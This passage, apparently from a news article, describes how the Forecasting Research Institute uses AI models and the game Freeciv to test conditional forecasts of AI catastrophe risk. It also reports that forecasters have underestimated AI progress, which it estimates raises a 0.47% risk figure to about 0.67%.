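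Policymakers usually need to know what an action would cause, which is harder still. Suppose forecasters say that a catastrophe is more likely if governments restrict AI. They might think restrictions backfire, or that governments impose them only when AI already looks dangerous. One remedy is to ask a model about every combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but not for a computer. To test such forecasts, FRI is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

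The third gap is AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that AI is a special case, and good forecasters can be surprised a few times. But if AI systems do underestimate how fast AI will improve, and faster improvement makes a catastrophe more likely, AIRO's figures are too low.

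FRI tried to measure how much this would matter by asking each model to predict the best score on the Epoch index six months ahead, and then to forecast the risk if the score reached the 75th percentile of that prediction. The forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%. However, AI systems have not yet shown that they are good at conditional forecasts like this one.
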